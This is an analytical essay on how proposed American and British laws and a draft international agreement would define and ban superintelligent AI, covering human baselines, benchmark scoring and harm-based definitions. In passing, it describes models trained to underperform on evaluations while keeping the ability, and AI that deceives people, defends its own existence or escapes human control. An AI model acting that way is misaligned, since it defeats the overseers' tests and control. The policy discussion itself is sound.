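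The American bill's definition is somewhat broader than the draft agreement's because it covers AI that could disempower humanity as well as AI that could destroy it. An AI that could take permanent control of every government while leaving people alive would count as superintelligence under the bill. It would count under the draft agreement only if it could also kill everyone, though an AI strong enough to take over the world probably could.

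This definition states the agreement's purpose, but the drafters clearly didn't expect inspectors to rely on it from day to day. The agreement gives developers a specific limit by prohibiting training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and it presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. An earlier version, written as a treaty, also backs up a ban on superintelligence with limits on computing power. It appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute.

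### What happens to a system that meets the definition

In both countries, the definition would determine which people and companies could be punished and which systems could be destroyed. Under the American bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new federal department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under the British draft, an individual could face life in prison, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. After a conviction, the court would have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of the model's weights and every copy and backup.

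Destroying a model that cost billions to train is hard to reverse if the definition is wrong. This is another reason it mattered that Sanders and Casar removed the word "match". Their first wording might have required the department to supervise the destruction of systems that were only as good as people.

For the next few years, though, the proxies would probably affect more companies than the definitions. The American bill pauses work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by training compute. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold in the House bill as $10^{25}$ operations, which the head of the new department would adjust every year. The one-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 12 times as many, so work on it would stop without anyone having to decide whether it was superintelligent.

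The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. After that, Stan explains, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so the definition would matter most at this stage. A chartered company would want to know whether its next model would exceed humans in most domains, and an official would have to answer.

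The British draft requires the government to monitor compute but sets no limit on it. It relies more on "precursor skills", such as the ability to break into computer networks or to manipulate people into causing serious harm. A developer who deliberately made a model much better at hacking could be guilty of helping to develop superintelligence, even if nobody could show that this or any other model met the bill's definition. Prosecutors would presumably prefer that case, because they would have to prove that the model had become better at hacking, not that it could defeat the state.

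The draft also contains careless errors. For example, the section on fines for ignoring the required precautions refers to section 13(7), which covers how often the Home Secretary must review an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliament's lawyers could easily correct this, but it suggests that nobody has yet examined the wording as closely as a defence barrister would.

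### Where the texts stand

None of these texts is law. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter records no debate on the Senate floor. Sanders introduced his bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and it went to the same committee. Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Associated Press considered the ban unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

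All three bills will expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and could change the definitions.

The next Congress will be friendlier to a ban. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original supporter of the House bill, wants a superintelligence ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. It isn't clear how many of her colleagues agree, and Lau and colleagues describe Democrats still arguing over whether to set up a special committee on AI. Democrats are also four short of the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence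 wins", could veto a ban, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

The British government refused to support Sobel's bill before he had presented it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbench MP rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Sobel named Friday 13 November 2026 for the second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's purpose. The Commons takes private members' bills in order that day until the afternoon. If MPs don't reach a bill in time, a single member can block it by calling out "object".

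The bill can be useful to ControlAI even if it doesn't pass. The group describes it as a first step towards an international agreement, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose bills like this to draw attention to an issue. A government that wanted a ban would now have several definitions to start from, but it couldn't simply combine the American and British ones, because they differ on whether a superintelligence has to be more intelligent than people.

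## Better than which humans?

Neither the summary of the American bill nor its press release specifies which humans a superintelligence must outperform. On the day he announced the ban, Sanders wrote on X that superintelligence is "an artificial mind smarter than any human", Axios reported. An AI that outperformed everyone except a few hundred brilliant specialists would not meet that description, but it could easily meet the looser wording of the summary that Sanders and Casar published the same day.

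People differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single "human level", as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out. A definition that compares a system with humans therefore needs a human baseline, which specifies the people an examiner compares the system with and the tools, time and pay they get.

### From the ordinary adult to all of humanity

A drafter could choose from at least seven baselines. The table below assumes a law like the American bill, which covers AI that does better than people in most fields.

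| Baseline | What the ban would cover |
|---|---|
| Median adult | Probably some chatbots already on sale, because most adults have no training in most fields |
| Well-educated adult | Slightly fewer systems, because a graduate is still an amateur outside one or two subjects |
| Median professional | AI that does the typical worker's job better than the worker does, which is close to what many companies mean by AGI |
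| 90th-percentile expert | AI that outdoes most senior specialists, though the best ones can still correct it |
| Best living individual | AI that no single person can beat |
| Best team | AI that a leading laboratory or firm can't beat by putting its specialists together |
| Humanity as a whole | AI that can outdo everyone's combined efforts, by which time nobody might be able to enforce the law |

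Whether an AI system counts as better than humans depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades AI by the share of people it outperforms at most mental tasks. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper counts only adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's English essays only with those of literate, fluent adults.

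In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later paper from the same company, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a wider pool, a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. If one adult in a thousand can read a chest X-ray, a program that reads X-rays a little better than guesswork would be well above the median of that sample but near the bottom of a pool of trained readers. A law that refers to "domains or tasks" would have this problem, which Burnell and colleagues mostly avoid by testing basic faculties such as memory and reasoning.

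In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a "well-educated adult". They adapted tests that psychologists use on people and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, where 100% means matching such an adult across ten areas of ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, gives this one a high mark for the precision of its comparison group. That may be fair by the standards of psychology, but "well-educated" would be hard to apply in a criminal trial. A school-leaving certificate is a better criterion because a court can check who has one.

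The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future of AI, uses a higher baseline in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It counts a system as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that met this standard might still be worse than the top tenth of lawyers.

"Smarter than any human" could mean that a system beats each person overall or that it beats the best specialist in every field, and a drafter has to say which. Suppose the world's best chemist scores 95 out of 100 in chemistry and 40 in both law and history, and the best lawyer and best historian are just as lopsided. A system that scored 90 in all three subjects would have a far higher average than any of them, 90 against about 58, but would lose to each of them in that person's own subject. Morris and colleagues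 compare systems with people task by task. They call AlphaFold superhuman because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, although it does nothing else.

A team can combine the expertise of a chemist, a lawyer and a historian, so it is harder to beat than any one of them. Hendrycks and colleagues want to define human-level AI, so they expressly exclude a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know. Google DeepMind's definition of ASI instead uses a baseline of tens of thousands of experts. The draft international agreement effectively uses the highest baseline, humanity as a whole.

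### Tools, time, pay and practice

Even when a law specifies which people to compare an AI system with, an examiner can raise or lower the baseline by changing the conditions in which those people work. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to have the same instructions and tools. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the people should be able to search it too, though the test would then measure searching more than memory. Morris and colleagues would let the choice of tools depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

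How much time the humans get matters just as much. A mathematician with a month to find a proof is much harder to beat than the same mathematician with an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, describes their abilities by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks they can complete. But it has measured human times for only a few of its longest tasks and estimated the others, presumably because hiring specialists for days at a time is expensive.

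Badly designed pay can make people score below their ability. The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, objects that this rewarded people for giving up quickly on hard puzzles and looking for easier ones. In the next round of tests, a few participants did rush through in that way, and the foundation excluded their sessions. Including such sessions would lower the human baseline, so an AI system would appear superhuman sooner.

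Practice can greatly change a test result. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each person gets one attempt at an unfamiliar video game with no instructions. The foundation also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with and without software that researchers had designed for a few of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another. A law that let developers prepare their systems for a test but gave people no chance to practise would treat some systems as superhuman only because of that preparation.

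The hardest condition to settle is whether the people in the comparison may use AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. As more mathematicians use AI, a baseline that excludes it will describe fewer of them.

If the human baseline includes people using AI, it rises with each new model. Suppose a mathematician using this year's best model can solve 60 problems out of 100. Next year's model solves 70 by itself, so it looks superhuman until the mathematician is allowed to use it and solves 75. A ban with this baseline might never apply to any system, because a person who can use the system under test can match it by submitting its answers.

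A law could avoid this by giving the people only the tools that existed by a fixed date. Google DeepMind's report on ASI, for example, limits its experts to the technology of 2010. But examiners would find it harder each year to recruit experts who still work well without newer tools.

### How researchers collect human scores

The ARC Prize Foundation has run some of the larger studies of human performance on an AI test. For ARC-AGI-2, it tested 407 people in 515 sessions. For ARC-AGI-3, it recruited members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it.

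When the test came out in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported. By late April the foundation had replaced it with the median, partly because one lucky choice early in a game could make a player look unusually efficient. The score for each level, ignoring a cap on very efficient play, is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is the number of moves in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the AI takes. Suppose the second-best person finishes a level in 10 moves, the median person in 16 and the AI in 20. The AI scores 25% against the second-best person and 64% against the median. The ARC Prize Foundation says that in practice this change and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. Researchers are right to correct a test like this, but a company would have good reason to complain if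 an examiner changed the meaning of "human" a few weeks after the company had started training a model.

The new baseline is the median of the players who completed the level, not of everyone who tried it. In one public game, only two of 12 players finished, so the baseline for its last level comes from two unusually good players.

A panel of ten people also reveals very little about the best people in the world. The chance that ten randomly chosen people include at least one from the top 1% is

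$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

or slightly under one in ten. An examiner would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including one, and about three million to have the same chance of including somebody with a one-in-a-million talent. Burnell and colleagues mention a related difficulty, which is that researchers can't easily estimate the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample. A law that refers to the best living person would need examiners to go and find experts.

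Experts aren't always available. Epoch AI held a competition for teams of people on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* says that all-expert teams would have been ideal, but most teams had about as many undergraduates as experts. Many participants came from Boston's mathematics community, which has few specialists in mathematical analysis. Their results are useful, but they don't show the limit of what a human team can do.

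*Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human baselines and identified shortcomings in how researchers had constructed them. A longer version, *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, argues that existing methods are too weak and too poorly documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI. That is a serious problem for a criminal law that would depend on such a difference.

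Disclosure rules would help a little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the developers recruited them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on test results to show they have obeyed a law should also disclose the credentials and pay of the people who wrote the hardest questions. Without such rules, a company could make its system look less than superhuman by hiring the strongest opponents it could find and paying them well, while a prosecutor would have an incentive to choose weaker opponents.

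### One score, three baselines

ARC-AGI-2 shows how much the choice can matter. The LessWrong post compares AI scores with human performance on the 120 tasks the foundation uses to test AI. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%. Suppose a law called any system superhuman at this test if it did better than the human baseline:

- The average participant solved about half the tasks. On average 4.8 people solved each one, out of the nine or ten who tried it, which gives between 48% and 53%. Gemini is superhuman by a wide margin.
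- The participants as a group get 100%, which is the human score on the foundation's leaderboard. It means that at least two people solved at least part of every task. Gemini falls 15 points short.
- The best individual has no score. Each participant attempted about 33 puzzles from an original pool of 1,848, so nobody took the whole test, and nobody can say whether Gemini would have beaten the best of them.

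The human baseline also depends on the choice of tasks. The foundation's paper gives an average human success rate of 75% on a larger set, but the post's author thinks that set is mostly easier public puzzles. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, scored 52.9% on the 120 tasks, roughly level with the average participant on those tasks. Comparing that score with the 75% would wrongly make the model look far below human level.

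An earlier argument about GPT-4 also arose from the choice of comparison group. Many people repeated the claim that the model had scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a later analysis that put it in the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam, and the 48th of those who passed. A law against AI that beat the median would have covered GPT-4 if it used everyone who took the exam as the comparison group, but not if it used only those who passed.

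### A baseline for prison and a baseline for warning

A criminal offence should compare a system with the best living specialists in each field. The American bill's penalties include 20 years in prison, and under a median baseline, people who make ordinary commercial products could face them. The higher baseline is also close to what Sanders told the public he wanted to ban.

To make this baseline practical, the law could have a regulator appoint a panel of leading specialists in each field, test them with fixed tools, time and pay, and publish their scores. The panel wouldn't include the best person alive in every subject, but developers would know in advance which scores their systems must not exceed.

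The objection is that a system able to beat the leading specialists in most fields might already be beyond its developers' control. This doesn't justify imprisoning people for building a system that only outperforms the average accountant, but it does show that the law should not rely on this offence alone.

An early-warning threshold should use the 90th-percentile professional as its baseline. A regulator can estimate that level by testing a few hundred ordinary practitioners in each occupation, without finding the best one in the world. A developer whose system crossed the threshold would have to report the result and accept closer testing, so a mistaken baseline would cost money but would not lead to imprisonment.

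Systems will cross this line in some occupations long before others, and have probably crossed it in a few already. Officials may therefore learn to ignore a warning that is always on. They could reduce that risk by publishing the number of occupations in which the best system is above the line, because a rise from 10 to 40 in a single year would be hard to ignore.

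## Which tasks count when abilities are uneven?

Even if a law specifies exactly which humans a system must outperform, the system may beat those people at some tasks and lose to them at others. AI models are uneven in this way. Mathematicians increasingly use AI in their research, so models are evidently useful even to experts. Models are also good at some kinds of programming. The sponsors' press release for the American bill, in the Orlando Advocate, lists hacking and automating AI research among the abilities that had become known in recent months. The sponsors have an obvious reason to stress such abilities, but the attack by OpenAI's agents that summer supports their claim about hacking.

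The same models can do poorly at tasks that look no harder. The software that helped Claude Opus 4.6 get a near-perfect score on one video game did not help it on another. Models have since improved at such games, but guessing one ability from another is still risky.

Much of the unevenness comes from training. Developers have vast amounts of text about science, history and programming. A computer can also check whether a program runs or a sum is right, so developers can reward correct answers millions of times. Other abilities are harder to train this way. A model's parameters also normally stay fixed after its release, so it doesn't learn from yesterday's work as a new employee would.

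### Ten areas of ability

Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI using a well-educated adult as the baseline, measured this unevenness in October 2025. They took ten broad areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each area is worth up to ten points.

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
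|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability about dice | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Say whether two sequences of tones are the same | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Summarise the end of a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
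| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, and newer models would presumably do better, but the scores show how unevenly abilities can develop. In two years, OpenAI's models went from four points to ten in mathematics but stayed at zero in storing long-term memories.

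A drafter couldn't use this test for a superintelligence ban without changing it, because the scale stops at human level. A model that does calculus as well as a good student gets the same ten points for mathematics as one that is better than every living mathematician. For superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues repeat Bostrom's 2014 definition.

They also expect people to grade systems by hand and reach different totals. Such differences are fine for research, but in a trial each side would hire its own grader.

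The total score can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, yet their score adds the parts together, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. They admit that a system could score 90% overall with zero for storing memories, and would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile. The evaluation programme in S. 2938 could do that, since its purpose, according to the text on Congress.wiki, includes giving Congress "comprehensive empirical evaluations and risk assessments". But a jury has to find a defendant guilty or not guilty, so a criminal law also needs a rule for deciding from the profile whether a system counts as superintelligent.

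### "All", "most" and "a broad range"

The drafts and their supporters use different quantifiers. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer who co-chairs Parliament's all-party group on AI described superintelligence as surpassing human intelligence "across all domains". The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* says "essentially all cognitive tasks". The American bill first said "a broad range of domains or tasks" and later "most domains". Roll Call reported that the bill covers AI that exceeds human cognition "across domains", with no quantifier.

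To apply any of these phrases, a court needs a list of tasks, a way of counting them and a rule for combining the scores. Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release includes a list.

The choice of list affects each phrase differently. "Most" refers to a proportion. A system that leads on 60 out of 100 tasks is banned, but if a regulator adds 30 tasks that the system is bad at, it leads on less than half the list and becomes legal again. "A broad range" refers to variety. The same 60 tasks cover the same fields on the longer list, so the system would probably still be banned. "Essentially all" depends on how many exceptions a court will allow, and on a list of ten domains, a single exception is 10% of the list.

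Counting domains is hard because someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three areas, and GPT-5 did badly in all of them. If they had treated memory as one area, averaged its three scores and weighted the resulting eight areas equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 65% instead of 57%. Neither division is wrong, but a company whose model was close to a legal limit would argue for the one that kept the model under it.

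### Three combining rules and one invented system

Suppose that an examiner has a list of $n$ domains and scores a system in each, with the human baseline set at 100. Call the system's score in domain $i$ $s_i$. The examiner could use the lowest score:

$$M = \min(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n)$$

If $M$ is above 100, the system beats the humans at everything. Alternatively, the examiner could calculate the share of domains in which the system is ahead:

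$$P = \frac{\text{number of domains with } s_i > 100}{n}$$

A third option is a weighted mean, in which each domain gets a weight $w_i$ for its importance and the weights add up to one:

$$W = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

A hypothetical system scores above the human baseline in eight of ten domains: 180 in mathematics, 170 in hacking, 160 in factual knowledge, 150 in languages, 140 in AI research, 130 in persuasion, 120 in writing and 110 in planning. It scores only 40 in spatial reasoning and 20 in long-term memory.

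| Rule | Result | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| "All": the lowest score must be above 100 | 20 | No |
| "Essentially all": ahead in at least 90% of domains | 80% | No |
| "Most": ahead in more than half of the domains | 80% | Yes |
| Mean above 100, with equal weights | 122 | Yes |
| Mean above 100, with a quarter of the weight on each weak domain | 87.5 | No |

"A broad range" doesn't translate into a formula, but eight such different domains would surely satisfy it.

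The mean depends heavily on the weights. The eight strong domains average 145 and the two weak ones 30, so the system no longer counts as superintelligent once the weak pair carries more than about 39% of the weight. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting is one of many reasonable choices. A legislature could set its own weights, but it would have to justify giving spatial reasoning, for example, a tenth of the total rather than a twentieth.

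A mean also lets one very high score outweigh all the others. A calculator that scored 1,100 in arithmetic and zero in the other nine domains would average 110. An examiner can prevent this by capping each domain at 100, as Hendrycks and colleagues in effect do. But then no system can average more than 100, so a capped mean can't identify a superintelligence. With the cap, the invented system would score 86 and fall short of AGI.

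The overall mean also depends on how performance is measured. Suppose the system scores 180 in mathematics because it solves 90 problems out of 100 and the humans solve 50. If the examiner counted mistakes instead, the system would have 10 and the humans 50, so it would be five times as good and score 500. Its overall mean would rise from 122 to 154, although the system had not changed.

The share of domains avoids this difficulty, because the examiner only has to establish who did better in each one. That makes it the best of the three rules for a criminal law, but it ignores how far ahead the system is. To capture Bostrom's "greatly", a drafter could count only domains where the system scores at least 150. The invented system would then lead in only four domains out of ten, so it would be legal under "most", but the examiner would again need a defensible way to measure the size of a lead.

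### Leaving a gap on purpose

If a ban covers only AI that beats people at everything, one missing skill can exempt a dangerous system. A hypothetical system that hacks and does AI research far better than the humans it is compared with would still be legal if it had a terrible memory.

That weakness might not slow it down. Developers already make up for poor long-term memory by giving a model very long inputs, such as all the code for a piece of software, and for unreliable recall by letting it search documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. They are right to discount them when studying how a mind works, but a law about danger should count them, because a system that relies on workarounds can still do harm.

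A strict rule also makes the ban easy for developers to avoid. A company could leave music out of the training data, and its model would never judge a tune as well as a musician. This would leave the model's other abilities intact, and hardly any customers would mind. The company could also train the model to do badly on one of the examiner's tests while keeping the underlying ability, which is one reason to cover systems that somebody can easily modify.

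A developer would lose more by creating gaps under the share rule. It would have to make the invented system worse than people in three more domains, leaving it ahead in only five of ten, so that it no longer leads in most of them. If its customers were engineers, the developer might give up languages and writing with little loss, but the third domain would probably be something they pay for.

A deliberate gap in a model's abilities can be a safety measure rather than a way to evade the ban. Sanders and Casar want the new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. A developer who left hacking out of a model from the start would be doing much the same thing, and the law should encourage that. But a strict rule would exempt a company for leaving out music just as it would for leaving out hacking.

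### Useful tools under a loose rule

A loose rule could instead ban useful specialised systems. A drug-design system might beat specialists at predicting the shapes of proteins, spotting toxic compounds, planning chemical reactions, analysing trial data and finding relevant papers. Those tasks come from biology, chemistry, medicine and statistics, so a prosecutor could plausibly say that they cover "a broad range", even if the system can't write a persuasive letter or break into a computer. Casar told reporters that he looked forward to AI's "medical breakthroughs", so he presumably doesn't want the designers of such a system to face prison.

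The wording "most domains" would exempt this system from the ban if the list of domains were balanced, but not if a regulator drew the list mainly from existing AI tests, many of which cover mathematics, science and programming. A drafter who uses "most" should therefore specify the domains in advance and include some in which machines still perform poorly.

### Counting only dangerous abilities

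Both errors arise partly because the lists include tasks, like solving crosswords, that have nothing to do with the danger. A drafter could keep only the abilities that would help a system escape human control, such as AI research, hacking, persuasion and planning.

The invented system scores 140, 170, 130 and 110 on those four. Its lowest score is now 110, so even the strict rule covers it. Its bad memory no longer exempts it, and a poor ear for music wouldn't either. The developer could still escape the ban by making the system worse than people at hacking or AI research, but that would make it safer if the weakness were real.

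Deciding how many of the four abilities a system must have is harder. If the ban requires all four, a system that excels at hacking and can improve its own successors would be legal as long as it was not good at persuasion. If one is enough, the ban would cover a delivery company's route planner, which plans routes better than any driver, as well as tools that find security flaws so that engineers can fix them.

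AI research probably deserves special treatment, because a system that is good enough at it can help supply whatever skills are missing. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Recursive AI" for a system that can do all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly more advanced AI. They think it could lead to superintelligence. A sensible rule might therefore ban a system that outdoes specialists at AI research and at one or more of the other three. This rule would allow the route planner and the security tool, but would ban a system that could hack and build its own successors, even if it were bad at persuasion.

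But people who worry about superintelligence disagree about what belongs on the list. Roll Call reports that the American bill's "precursor characteristics" include a system's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions and help with weapons. Sanders also told reporters that he feared for the global financial system, which would suggest adding the ability to manipulate markets. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "Self-Sustaining AI" that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. None of the four abilities quite covers sustaining itself in this way, though it seems at least as important as persuasion.

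The legal consequences of having a listed ability can also be unclear. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary of the American bill treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, but Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display it. If Roll Call is right, a company whose software adjusts its own settings could be breaking the law.

Even a good list of tasks and a good rule for counting them wouldn't really define superintelligence. A system that beat everyone at AI research and hacking but couldn't follow a novel or understand a photograph would be extremely dangerous, yet few people would call it superintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Cyberwarfare AI", for a system that can attack power grids and banks, and they point out that some dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI.

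Courts sometimes refuse to apply a legislature's definition of a word when it differs too much from ordinary usage. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The chemicals fit the literal federal definition of a "chemical weapon", but in 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily use the term for what she had done. A developer accused of building a superintelligence would likewise argue that nobody would ordinarily use that term for a system that can't understand a photograph.

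It would be better to reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems that outperform people in most domains on a broad, published list, and to ban dangerous combinations of abilities under a separate name. Campaigners may find the second ban harder to explain in a slogan, but it would probably apply first, because a system needs far fewer skills to be dangerous than to outperform people at most things.

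## Can superintelligence be defined by the harm it could do?

A harm-based definition, like those in the draft international agreement and the British bill, avoids most of the arguments about which people to compare an AI with, and on which tasks. An inspector would ask whether an AI could destroy humanity, and a British court would ask whether it could overpower the state. Neither would need a list of domains or a panel of leading chemists for comparison. A system that could defeat the army would be illegal even if it had a very poor memory.

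Defining superintelligence by the harm it could do also puts the reason for the ban into the law. Miotti fears swarms of AI that could "overpower governments and their national security institutions", but he considers AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy. A definition based on the ability to overpower governments separates the AI he fears from the AI he considers vital fairly well.

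A definition based on harm is also hard to evade. A company couldn't escape the ban by leaving music out of the training data so that its model lacks one human skill. It would have to make the model unable to do the harm, which would serve the ban's purpose.

### Banning an outcome

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* (2025), Katalina Hernandez, a corporate lawyer who has worked for technology companies, argues against defining the banned AI by the harm it causes. If a law defines it only as whatever leads to human extinction, she writes, nobody can apply the law until the damage is done. She wants the law to forbid precursors, the abilities and activities that make the disaster possible. Similarly, regulators can already fine a company under European data-protection law for poor security, even if nobody has stolen any data.

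This objection is good against a slogan but weaker against the bills and the draft agreement. "Could destroy humanity" describes a capacity, and a system can have a capacity before anyone uses it. Police can arrest a man with a bomb in his garage before it explodes. A commenter doubted that most proposals define AGI by outcome, because the proposals they had heard of mostly limited training compute or chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was "probably too broad" and said she had meant the language campaigners use.

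Her objection is stronger when it comes to proof. A chemist can show that the material in the garage explodes by setting off a gram of it, but there is no small, safe test of whether an AI system could cause human extinction. Conclusive proof would come too late, so a prosecutor would have to rely on a forecast.

An earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, had asked how much of a problem it is that AGI is hard to define, given that courts use fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernandez answers that society can survive an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong manslaughter verdict. She also worries about evasion. She compares AI companies to multinationals that arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law, and guesses that the multinationals get away with about 80% of what the law was meant to stop. She expected legislators to copy the European Union's AI Act, which bans selling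 and using certain systems but not developing them, and relies mainly on fines. The two bills of 2026 are harsher, since both threaten individuals with prison.

Hernandez would model a better law on nuclear arms control. She cites thresholds of 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium, and the ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres for missiles. For AI, she suggests thresholds for abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources and systematically deceiving people, though only as illustrations.

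The nuclear comparison supports her less than she thinks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons, but it doesn't define a nuclear weapon or mention 8 kilograms. International inspectors use that figure as roughly the amount of plutonium that might be enough for a bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms, but a country without nuclear weapons that built a copy today would still break the treaty. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement, not a treaty. Officials use these numbers to help enforce a broad prohibition, not as a substitute for one.

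### The tax office in Tokyo

One commenter replied to Hernandez that detailed lists tend to stop serving their purpose, as the American assault weapons ban did. The commenter wanted the leaders of the United States and China to publish a long list of forbidden acts and add that any newly discovered way to build a superintelligence is forbidden too. The commenter imagined a company that engineers an airborne form of Ebola in a badly run laboratory while its lawyers look for loopholes. A sensible regulator would stop the company even if it was technically complying. The example is persuasive partly because everyone already knows what Ebola does.

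Another commenter suggested starting with an overbroad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because opponents of a ban may gain influence while drafters look for the perfect wording.

The strongest reply came from a lawyer in Tokyo, who disputed the claim that companies will always exploit an unclear line. Japan's tax authority, the commenter wrote, keeps some of its lines ambiguous on purpose and decides for itself when violating the spirit of the law counts as breaking it. It also publishes answers to questions from company lawyers. The answers don't protect anyone who exploits a loophole in bad faith, but companies take them seriously. An AI authority could do the same, helping companies that want to understand the rules and being ruthless with those that try to get around them.

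Hernandez answered that she couldn't see this working in Europe without strict liability, holding a company responsible whatever its intentions. She also feared that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The commenter replied that any global treaty needs the power to deal with that, and noted that multinationals dislike the Japanese legal system.

One person's professional experience isn't strong evidence about a whole tax system. But if the description is right, a vague rule can deter well-advised companies when they trust and fear the official who applies it. Such a rule would suit a regulator who answers questions before a training run, but not a criminal court in Britain or America, where judges can't imprison someone for breaking the spirit of a statute. A tax authority can still collect the money if it decides two years late, but an AI authority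 that decides late might be unable to prevent or undo the harm.

### What "could" leaves out

Whether a system can do a particular harm depends on more than the system. It also depends on what the system has access to, who helps it and how well its targets defend themselves:

$$p = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{system}, \text{access}, \text{help}, \text{defences})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the system would succeed if it tried to cause the harm under those conditions. The British definition mentions only the system and the authorities it might overcome. It doesn't specify the other conditions or how large $p$ must be before a court should conclude that the system "can" cause the harm.

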